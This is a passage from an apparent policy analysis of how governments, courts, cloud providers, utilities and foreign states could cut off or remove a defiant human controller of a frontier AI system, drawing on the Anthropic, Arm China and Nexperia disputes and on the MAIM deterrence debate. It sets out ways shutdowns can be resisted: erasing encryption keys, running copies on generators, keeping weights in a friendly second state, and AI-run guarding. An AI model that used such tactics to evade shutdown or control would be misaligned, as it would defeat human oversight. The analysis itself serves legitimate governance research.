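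A developer may have no leverage over a copy that a government runs itself. If the defiant controller were a military command, its supplier could withhold upgrades and support, but the command could keep using the model it already had.

The government also depended on Anthropic's AI. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and expected Anthropic to keep providing it in the meantime. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Two weeks after the June order, the government exempted organisations that defend critical infrastructure. A host state that uses the controller's AI may start a cut-off quickly and then find that it depends on the AI too much to continue.

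### Does the controller get a warning?

Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the government, normally requires officials to tell a company what they plan to do and let it respond before they act. This requirement would ruin most attempts to remove a defiant controller, who could use a week's notice to copy the weights to a dozen places.

In an emergency, American law lets the government act first and hear objections later. Judge Lin's order mentions an established example, freezing the money of a suspected terrorist group, where a warning would give the group time to move its funds. The Pentagon couldn't use this exception. It controlled which version of Claude it ran, so waiting for Anthropic to reply would have done no harm.

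The argument would be far stronger against a controller who had lost a valid vote, changed the passwords and refused to leave. Weights are even easier to move than money and harder to get back, so a court might well accept a sudden cut-off with a hearing a few days later. No court has yet had to decide this for an AI system.

### Orders to a controller who refuses

Anthropic switched off its models when the Commerce Department told it to, and it fought the Pentagon by legal means. The two cases show how a host state can stop a company that accepts the law, but a backstop is meant for controllers that don't.

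A court can punish someone who ignores its orders with daily fines or jail. These penalties work on people the police can find and money held in a bank. They don't stop a server, and a controller who has moved abroad with the passwords may not care about them.

An order is more useful against the people and companies around the controller than against the controller itself. Under the American rules of civil procedure, an injunction also binds anyone who knows of it and is "in active concert or participation" with the people it names. In 2015 record companies won an order against the unknown operators of a copycat of the music site Grooveshark. Cloudflare, whose network delivered the site to visitors, argued that the order didn't apply to it, but a federal judge in New York ruled that it did.

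A cloud provider that knowingly kept a defiant controller's machines running would be in a similar position to Cloudflare. The case for binding it looks stronger, because a cloud provider runs the computers, while Cloudflare only delivered the site. The order would also give the provider legal cover for the cut-off, which its standard contract doesn't provide.

Someone must first get that order from a court. A company's board could seek one by suing its dismissed chief executive, but an international body could not expect a country's courts to enforce its vote unless that country had passed a law or ratified a treaty giving the vote legal effect.

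### Other powers to order a stop

Governments have several other statutes they might use, and at least one has been proposed for the purpose.

| Power | What a government could order | Weak point against a defiant controller |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter (US) | No access for foreign users or staff without a licence | Domestic use stays lawful |
| Supply-chain exclusion (US) | No use in certain government systems | Affects sales, not machines |
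| Defense Production Act (US) | Companies must give priority to defence needs | Nobody has used it to shut down an AI developer |
| Emergency sanctions (US) | Freeze assets and ban dealings | Needs a foreign threat |
| AI Act (EU) | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Backed by fines, and limited to the EU market |
| Shutdown bill of July 2026 (US, proposed) | Throttle or shut down an AI system | Not law, and the fines may be too small |

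The *Defense Production Act*, a Korean War law that Congress renews periodically, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic provide more, but a president could also try to use it for a cut-off by ordering Cloud X to give the controller's 40 units to the government. The Act shields companies from damages claims for what they do to comply, which would protect Cloud X if its tenant sued. The president would need to show that national defence required the machines. That might not be hard with AI chips as scarce as they were in 2026, but a court could object if the machines then stood idle.

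The *sanctions power* comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat largely from abroad, the president can freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest and ban dealings with a person or company. Sanctions take effect quickly, and cloud providers take them seriously, as Microsoft did with Nayara Energy.

A purely domestic dispute over who runs an American AI company wouldn't meet the requirement of a foreign threat. But the government can sanction an American organisation over its links to a foreign one. In 2004 the Treasury froze the assets of the Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi charity, over suspected ties to terrorism. An appeals court later found that the Treasury hadn't given the branch proper notice of its reasons, but let the designation stand. Sanctions would be easy to impose on a controller who was taking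 money or orders from a hostile state, but not on one who had simply refused to accept a vote.

The European Union's *AI Act* comes closer to what a removal needs, because its powers apply specifically to AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments instead. This dialogue suits a regulator and a company that both want a solution, but with a defiant controller it would mostly cause delay.

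A provider that ignores the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's power covers models on the European market, so a controller who gave up its European customers would escape most of the pressure. The Commission can't order a data centre in Indiana to shut down, and the relevant article doesn't mention chips, electricity or cloud accounts even for data centres in Europe.

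The *shutdown bill*, introduced in Congress in July 2026, is the most direct of these proposals. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle or shut down an AI system, with fines of up to 20 million dollars a day for disobedience. For a company with annual sales of 40 billion dollars, the maximum European fine would be 1.2 billion dollars. The American fines, at their maximum rate, would exceed that after 60 days.

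A fine of $20 million a day is still small for a large developer. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was more than $100 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would add less than a fifth to it. A controller could accept that increase if it believed that its system would soon be worth far more, or would make the controller impossible to remove.

Fining the company during a removal would also take money from its shareholders, who may be the people who voted the controller out, and the controller's successor would inherit the debt. Personal fines and prison sentences avoid this problem, but only if the authorities can catch the controller. A law meant as a backstop would work better if it put the duty to cut off service on cloud providers, network operators and electricity companies, which have little reason to defy the state and can do so directly.

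In the invented example, state A could reach 60 of the 100 units by ordering Cloud X and Cloud Y to cut the controller off at the same moment, without warning it. If the providers obeyed, the rented machines could be off within the hour. An order from state A would have no direct force over the 15 units in state B. The remaining 25 are at the controller's own site in state A. The government could order the phone and electricity companies to disconnect the building, but staff inside could keep the machines running on generators until the fuel ran out.

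## Can a host government seize the sites and install someone else?

Without waiting for the generators to run out of fuel, State A could send police into the controller's first site, take the 25 units there and give them to a successor. That would achieve more than a shutdown, but whoever seizes a data centre doesn't automatically get the AI system that runs in it.

### Getting in

A government needs legal authority to enter the sites, and the kind of authority affects what it can do afterwards. A search warrant lets police seize servers as evidence but not run the business. A court order putting a new director in charge of the company is more useful, because the director gets the right to use the building, the machines and the contracts.

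A president can also try to requisition a site. Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. The seizure was still easy to carry out, because the steel companies' presidents followed his order to keep running the mills for the government with the same staff, but a defiant controller wouldn't cooperate like that.

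A data centre's fences, guards and locked doors couldn't keep out a determined police force for long. The bigger danger is that staff might make the weights unusable before the police get in. If the controller has encrypted its stored weights, someone can erase the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long, in less than a second. The files would then be useless to anyone without another copy of the key.

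Cutting the power first could make the encrypted files harder to read. A running server usually keeps the decryption key in its memory, which is erased when the power goes off. After that, the server has to get the key from a person or another machine, which may be abroad. Police have the same problem with laptops. In 2013, FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market, in a San Francisco library. Two of them staged a quarrel behind him so that a colleague could grab his laptop while it was unlocked.

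A government therefore has to decide in advance whether it wants to install a successor. If it does, it should block the outside network lines, get in quickly and keep the machines running. If it only wants to stop the system, it should cut the power.

### What comes with the building

| What the successor needs | Does it come with the site? |
|---|---|
| Chips, cooling and internal network | Yes, unless the staff damage them |
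| Electricity | Usually, though the power plant may be somewhere else |
| Administrator access | Engineers can reset most machines by hand, but may erase data in the process |
| Weights | Only if there is a copy on site and someone can decrypt it |
| Encryption keys | Not reliably |
| Software for running the model | Partly, and free substitutes exist |
| Skilled staff | No |

Seizure reliably takes the chips away from the old controller, but it may not give the successor the old controller's model. If the weights are unreadable, the successor could ask a cloud provider with a licensed copy to supply the model, or spend months training a new one. It could also run a published model such as Kimi K3 on the seized chips. That might be enough to keep a public service going, but the successor would lack whatever made the original model worth fighting over.

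The staff are harder to replace than the software. A government can keep engineers out of a building, but it can't make them work well for someone they oppose. Large training runs need constant attention. Meta's Llama 3 run had about eight interruptions a day, and a new team would face similar faults on unfamiliar machines. Running a finished model is much easier, because the team can leave a broken server switched off.

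### Cutting the electricity

A large data centre typically connects to the high-voltage grid through its own substation. The electricity company can disconnect it within seconds by opening circuit breakers, often from a distant control room. Batteries then keep the machines running for a few minutes while backup generators start.

Texas has passed a law on disconnecting large electricity users, though its purpose is to prevent blackouts. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, includes backup-power rules for new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts. In an emergency, once the grid operator, ERCOT, has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have these customers told either to start their backup generators or to reduce their consumption, so a data centre with enough generators can comply and keep every machine running.

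The law also covers firm load shed, the more serious stage at which ERCOT orders electricity companies to cut customers off. Utility Dive explains that large, non-critical users must accept cuts at that stage, and that any equipment this requires has to be in place before they join the grid. Sites that joined before 2026 are exempt. The law doesn't let Texas disconnect a company because of who runs it, but newer sites will have the equipment for a quick disconnection, and a later law could allow its use for other purposes.

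Backup generators can't run for long at full load without refuelling. They burn roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 25,000 litres an hour, which is most of a road tanker. Police could turn the tankers away at the gate.

The controller could make the fuel last much longer by switching off most of the machines. A server with eight chips, enough to run Kimi K3, uses about 20 kilowatts including cooling. Enough diesel to run the site for one day at full load could run 50 of those servers for about 100 days. The real figure would be lower because big generators waste fuel at low output, but the last few copies of the model could still run for weeks.

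### Data centres with their own power plants

Some sites don't use the grid. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and can draw 946 megawatts for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that it had no utility power in May 2026. Its electricity came from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that by July the site had 69 turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. The older Colossus 1 uses both grid power and its own turbines. If the utility disconnected it, the turbines could still supply about 200 of its 500 megawatts.

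Private power plants are still fairly unusual but are spreading quickly. An earlier SemiAnalysis survey found that every major AI cluster outside Musk's companies ran on grid power. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* then counted 46 American data centres that planned to generate their own power, with 56 gigawatts of combined capacity, or about 30 per cent of all planned capacity. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 gigawatts of private power, and that the amount in operation had nearly doubled since June. Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers.

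Many of these plants may never be built. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, uses a broader definition and counts 189 gigawatts of gas plants in development for American data centres, but only 16.9 gigawatts were under construction. In one of the biggest proposals, Amazon plans up to 7.65 gigawatts of gas power at a site it has bought in West Texas, with no grid connection at first (Thomas, 2026, *Scoop*). Disconnection under Senate Bill 6 couldn't affect the site until it joined the grid.

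A private power plant changes who can cut a data centre's power, but someone usually still can. Gas turbines need a continuous supply of fuel, and few sites could store enough gas to run for long without a pipeline. Colossus 2's chips are in Tennessee but get their power from turbines in Mississippi, which gives Mississippi leverage over them. The site also depends on the lines that carry this power across the state border. In May 2026 its owner told a court that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

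So far the authorities have mostly protected that power supply. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April 2026, arguing that the turbines needed air-pollution permits. Mississippi had allowed them to run for a year without permits, and in July it let 13 of them stay longer. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official added that SpaceX's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work.

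A government that cut power to Colossus 2 to remove SpaceX's leadership would also shut down machines used by Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, which would have nothing to do with the dispute.

### How Shenzhen ended the Arm China dispute

At Arm China, the host government's help mattered more than force. Allen Wu, who had kept the company seal, was also the registered legal representative, the person who can sign for a company under Chinese law. A legal representative can obtain a new seal, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*, so the board could get around Wu if the authorities in Shenzhen, where the company was registered, accepted someone else in that role.

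On 28 April 2022 Arm China filed a change with the city's market regulator that made Liu Renchen its legal representative, according to Pan. An Arm spokesperson told Goh and Lee (2022) that the authorities then issued Liu a new seal and business licence. Arm (2022) announced the change with its owner SoftBank and the investment firm HOPU after a unanimous board vote.

Wu said that no such board meeting had been held, according to Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On*. Arm China's official social-media account published a letter that still recognised Wu as leader and was said to carry more than 430 staff signatures. A staff letter had far more effect at OpenAI the following year, when Microsoft was offering the signatories jobs and chips. At Arm China, staff support might have kept Wu in the building, but it couldn't make banks accept a seal that the city had replaced.

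Shenzhen's government seems to have had more than an administrative role in the change of leadership. SoftBank had to win its support before it could remove Wu, according to a summary in Caixin's *Company Index*. Liu sat on Shenzhen's political advisory committee and was a deputy dean at a research institute there. Choosing someone with these local ties may have been part of the deal, though nobody has published its terms.

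### Nexperia and the Chinese border

Nexperia shows what happens when the host states disagree. The company, which has its head office in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive. Nexperia's European factories produce wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, turned many of these wafers into finished products and accounted for about 70 per cent of the company's shipments.

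On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The minister didn't take over any factories, though headlines called the move a seizure. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year. Normal production could continue (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

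A court removed Zhang. The day after the minister's order, Nexperia board members told the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, that Zhang had favoured related Chinese businesses at Nexperia's expense. The court took its first measures the same day (CMS). By 7 October it had suspended Zhang, provided for a temporary director and put all but one of the company's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owned those shares but couldn't vote them. It kept control of the remaining share so that it could attend shareholder meetings, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

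This is about as well as a legal process can work as a removal backstop. Within a week, the court had replaced the person in charge without confiscating anything or stopping any machines, and the head office complied.

The Chinese operations did not. That month China barred Nexperia from exporting its products from the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Puts Export Controls on Nexperia After Dutch Takeover* (2025). Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reports that on 18 October the Chinese unit told its staff to follow local management and reject instructions from abroad. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the head office accused the Chinese units of taking their corporate seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and refusing to pay for wafers. Car makers around the world worried about running out of parts.

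The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive step after China had acted to restore supplies. Zhang did not get his job back, because the court's measures were separate from the minister's order. In February 2026 the court upheld its measures and ordered an investigation into how Zhang and others had run the company.

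The head office still had some remote control over its Chinese staff. The Chinese unit said that on 3 March 2026 the head office disabled all of the staff's office accounts, which locked them out of email and the software that manages production (Gasgoo, *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates*, 2026). Three days later the unit said most of its operations were working again. The Dutch side denied obstructing production and said the Chinese managers had been separating their computer systems since late 2025 (Roos, *Nexperia NL denies frustrating Chinese production*, 2026).

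By September the Dongguan plant was running again on wafers from other suppliers (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Nexperia (2026) acknowledged in August that it had no control over the breakaway units, after a Chinese court froze its shares in some of its Chinese subsidiaries. It has since demanded 2 billion dollars in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

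In November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech replied that the order had no legal effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials began asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia.

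Nexperia has written off its five lost Chinese subsidiaries. Its one-off losses for 2025 were 1.18 billion dollars, more than half its annual revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Revenue fell by only about 1 per cent that year. More than a year after the removal, Nexperia is in effect two companies, both still producing chips.

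Zhang's removal took effect immediately in Nijmegen but never in Dongguan. Wu's took effect in Shenzhen once the city backed it. Banks, police and company registries generally follow their own state, so a removal succeeds where that state supports it. It may also succeed where the state does not intervene. Nexperia's sites in Southeast Asia kept working with the Dutch head office, although the Amsterdam court had no power to send anyone into those factories.

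### An AI controller with sites in two states

The invented controller has 85 units in state A and 15 in state B. Suppose state A backs the removal. It orders Cloud X and Cloud Y to transfer the controller's accounts to the successor, cuts the network link between the two sites and sends police into the first one. If all this works, the successor has 85 units.

If state B also backs the removal, its police can take the remaining 15. If state B stays neutral, the staff at the second site may decide the outcome, and they might well follow whoever controls the payroll. If state B backs the old controller, state A's orders have no effect across the border, as happened with the Dutch court's. State B's courts could also freeze the successor's property there.

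Fifteen units would be plenty for the old controller to keep operating. If the 100 units equalled the low estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, the second site would have nearly 190,000 H100-equivalents, thousands of times what it takes to run one copy of a model.

The AI company would probably survive such a split more easily than Nexperia did. Nexperia's European factories needed Dongguan to finish their chips, and Dongguan needed European wafers, so the split hurt both sides for months. Two AI sites with the same weights can each run the model without the other. The removal could leave two controllers running the same system, with state B protecting the old one.

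State A could make this less likely by having the first site lock the second site's staff out of their accounts, as Nexperia's head office did to its Chinese unit in March 2026. But people with physical access to the machines can reset them, and the Chinese unit recovered most of its operations in about three days. State A would have to persuade state B to cooperate in that time. That could be difficult, since state B would get a leading AI developer on its territory by refusing.

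### When the state is the controller

If the government of state A is itself the defiant controller, the police and soldiers who would have to seize the site take orders from the government they are supposed to remove. A court can still rule against that government, but it needs armed people to enforce the ruling.

Governments can split in such a conflict, though. South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024, which suspended him from office. On 3 January 2025 investigators with a court warrant tried to arrest him for insurrection, but his guards blocked them at his residence for more than five hours. The investigators returned on 15 January with about 3,000 police officers and took him into custody after most of the guards stood aside. The investigators had a valid warrant both times, but they could not enforce it until the guards stopped obeying Yoon.

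An AI site under military guard would depend on whether its guards, its engineers and the people who run its power supply chose to cooperate. The fewer of them the controller needs, the fewer people can make a removal succeed by refusing to help the controller. If AI did much of the work of guarding and running the site, the controller might need very few people.

A regional government could try to cut a data centre's power or send in its own police, but a national government can usually overrule it. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in the army, and the students went to class. A governor who tried to shut down a national government's data centre could expect the same response.

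## What can states that host nothing do?

Most governments have none of a leading AI developer's machines on their territory, so they have no building to raid or power line to cut. Suppose state C hosts none of the hypothetical controller's 100 units but wants the removal to succeed. It could attack the machines, threaten to attack them, or withhold something that the controller or its host states need.

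### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain with a nearby strike. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. The attack was an act of war and had nothing to do with removing anyone from control of an AI system.

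Amazon divides each cloud region into zones with separate power and cooling, so the region can keep running if one fails. The strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline. Several large banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption.

At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs in the UAE to take several months (Khaleej Times (2026), *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*). A second zone in Bahrain also failed in April, which took Amazon's whole cloud region there offline. On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, and that its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027 (Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

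Those machines have been down far longer than the five weeks Parler was offline. But most of Amazon's customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An AI controller with a copy of its weights elsewhere could do the same if it could find enough chips.

The strikes were also imprecise, because a drone that can hit a chosen building can't single out one tenant inside it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. A US Air Force contractor said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data may have been affected.

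*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out that a data centre's guards and fences are there to stop intruders, not missiles. But Iran was attacking sites just across the Gulf, and most frontier compute is in the United States. Few countries could hit the United States with conventional weapons, and none could do so without expecting retaliation. If state C bordered state B, it might destroy the 15 units there, but the controller would still have 85.

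Governments and companies also adapt. In April the Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). By September the UAE was reportedly replacing its plan for a single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). Outsiders would have less leverage because these sites would be harder to destroy from abroad, but the UAE would keep its own because its police could still enter every one of them.

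### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed a system of threats against AI projects. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could dominate every other state. Its rivals couldn't trust it not to, so they would try to sabotage the project first. MAIM is meant to make this more orderly:

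1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, at first by spying and later through agreed inspections.
2. It tells them what it won't tolerate. The main example is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers.
3. If a rival does this anyway, the state sabotages the project covertly, for instance by spoiling a training run.
4. If the rival carries on, the state moves to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and eventually to targets unrelated to AI.

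If the threat works, nobody goes beyond the second step. The proposal also recommends building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough to make this work. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistaking this for a bid for dominance. They might also miss a real advance that needed few chips. The R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because it had taken much less computing than they expected.

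Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that going from automated research to superintelligence would probably take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They add that a threat needn't be exact, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the US government has never specified exactly what would trigger retaliation. This answers the complaint that the limits are vague better than it answers Arnold, because a training run on the other side of the world isn't obvious to everyone the way a blackout is.

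Another objection is that sabotage would only cause delay. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept going. A state that wanted to stop its rival would then have to threaten much more than the rival's AI, which would increase the risk of war.

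Hendrycks and Khoja think delaying a rival is still worthwhile. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and one that hardens its sites and refuses to talk reveals its intentions.

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of physical attack is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that each would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. The race may create the fear by itself, but a state with a sabotage plan ready could act on a false alarm much faster than a state without one.

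Better protection might make the system more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr nevertheless wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI sites, so that nobody could gain from striking first. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja argued that frontier data centres were too large and hot to put underground easily. A year later the UAE was considering underground sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. It hasn't built any, but the extra cost may look more acceptable after the Iranian strikes.

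### Could sabotage remove a controller?

Detection would be much easier in a removal because the controller has publicly refused, most of its sites are well known, and nobody needs to judge how close it is to superintelligence.

Most other options would be harder for a state that hosts nothing. If the host state supports the removal, it can send its own police, so sabotage is unnecessary. If it protects the controller, bombing the site means attacking that state. Sabotage that delays training wouldn't stop a removed controller from running its existing model, and destroying the data centre would leave the successor with nothing to run.

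The threat might work better against the host government than against the controller. State B could decide that protecting 15 units of somebody else's compute wasn't worth a conflict and send in its own police. But state B would have to believe the threat, and state C probably lacks the means to make it credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a system of mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can disrupt them. Few governments could see enough of an American or Chinese developer's projects, or disrupt them.

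Cyberattacks are cheaper than missiles, but the controller may have better AI than the attacker. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test from July 2026 in which the published model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. State C could be attacking with a model like Kimi K3 while the controller defends itself with a stronger one.

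### Small states with large suppliers

A few countries with little frontier compute have suppliers that every leading developer needs. These include ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, the South Korean memory makers, and the Japanese companies that make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print circuits.

These countries could slow a controller's growth by refusing exports. South Korea would find it hardest to act alone, because the American company Micron would still sell memory. The Dutch company ASML has no such competitor, but it makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the US government could retaliate by blocking their export.

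Japan tried something similar in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running with stocks, other suppliers and the shipments that Japan still approved. The controls also gave South Korea a reason to buy less from Japan, and it paid to develop its own sources. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after Seoul had proposed a way to settle the forced-labour claims.

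Woodward and Rogoyski find the same reaction in satellite navigation. The mere possibility that the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A supplier that cut off one AI controller would encourage every other developer to look for a substitute.

These countries also depend on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to act against an American controller that Washington is protecting. They have less left to withhold from a Chinese controller, because they have already restricted sales of advanced chip technology to China, largely at Washington's urging.

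### Gulf hosts under American conditions

The UAE is an intermediate case because it hosts data centres but needs American permission to equip them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, to get its five-gigawatt AI campus, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt, a fifth of the campus, equal to more than half the capacity it had at the end of 2025. If the site were running, the Emirati government could disconnect it within minutes. That would give the UAE, which has no leading AI developer, more immediate power over OpenAI than the Netherlands has. As of mid-September 2026, more than a year after the announcement, OpenAI hadn't signed a lease.

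If the UAE used that power against Washington's wishes, the United States could refuse export licences for newer chips, leaving the UAE with a very large data centre full of ageing ones. But those chips might be enough if the UAE's aim were to protect a controller whom Washington wanted removed.

### Customers and money

States that make no chips can still stop buying from the controller. They could ban its models, cancel public contracts with it and forbid local companies to pay it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes them reluctant to cut foreign users off. For the same reason, developers should fear losing those users.

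But a boycott would take a long time to hurt a well-funded controller. In May 2026 Anthropic raised 65 billion dollars, enough to pay for more than a year and a half of compute and infrastructure at its autumn rate of spending. A controller that kept control of that much money could last even longer, because without customers it would need less compute.

Refusing to invest could work faster on a developer that is about to run out of cash. Many AI developers rely on new funding because they spend far more than they earn, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider them commercially fragile. The UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, so it could make a developer's next funding round harder, but most countries don't have that much money to withhold.

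A boycott also hurts the countries that join it. Their companies would lose a tool they use, and their security agencies might lose help finding flaws before hackers do. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states keep their own copies of published models and enough chips to run them, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. This reserve is meant to protect them if a foreign government withdraws access, but it would also let a country stay in a boycott for longer. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3, eight times the minimum needed to run it, and a whole government would need many more.

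Countries could share the cost of building data centres. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together, the sites would have slightly fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figure, but plenty to run published models.

Countries could also bargain together. Woodward and Rogoyski want coalitions of dependent states to negotiate guarantees from the countries that produce frontier AI, such as consultation before any restriction on access and published criteria for imposing one. They suggest using the importance of companies like ASML and TSMC as leverage. A group that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as well as the large European market could threaten both a developer's chip supply and its sales, which no member could do alone.

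Such a coalition would probably use its strength to keep its access to AI, which its members need every day. Once it had a guarantee of access, joining a fight over who runs the company would put that guarantee at risk. State C's allies might be willing to vote for the removal but not to risk their access for it.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is almost constant and there is no wait for a grid connection. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100. That month Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. As of late 2026, no publicly known orbital system comes close to the computing power of a large data centre on the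 ground.

If these plans succeed, a controller's machines could pass over almost every country without being subject to its police. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. That state would legally be the host and could order the operator to shut the satellite down, but it couldn't easily send anyone to do so if the operator refused.

State C could ban ground stations on its territory and refuse to license the radio frequencies, but the satellites could pass their data to one another by laser and send it down in a friendlier country. Only a few states have shown that they can shoot down a satellite, and shooting down thousands would scatter debris through orbits that everyone uses. The controller would still need rockets to replace satellites as they wore out, so countries with launch sites would have the most leverage, but most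 countries without data centres have no launch sites either.

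## When would a cut-off fail or cost too much to use?

A cut-off fails if the controller can carry on with the compute it has left, or if the people who ordered it need the AI too much to keep the cut-off in place. In the invented example, the controller keeps 60 of its 100 units if only Cloud X cuts it off and 40 if both clouds do. If state A stops everything on its territory, including the controller's first site, only the 15 units in state B remain.

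### What 15 units can do

Suppose the 100 units equal OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate. A controller that lost 85 per cent of its machines would keep 15 units, or about 261,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two and a half times OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023, which was about 103,000 when ChatGPT was already a year old.

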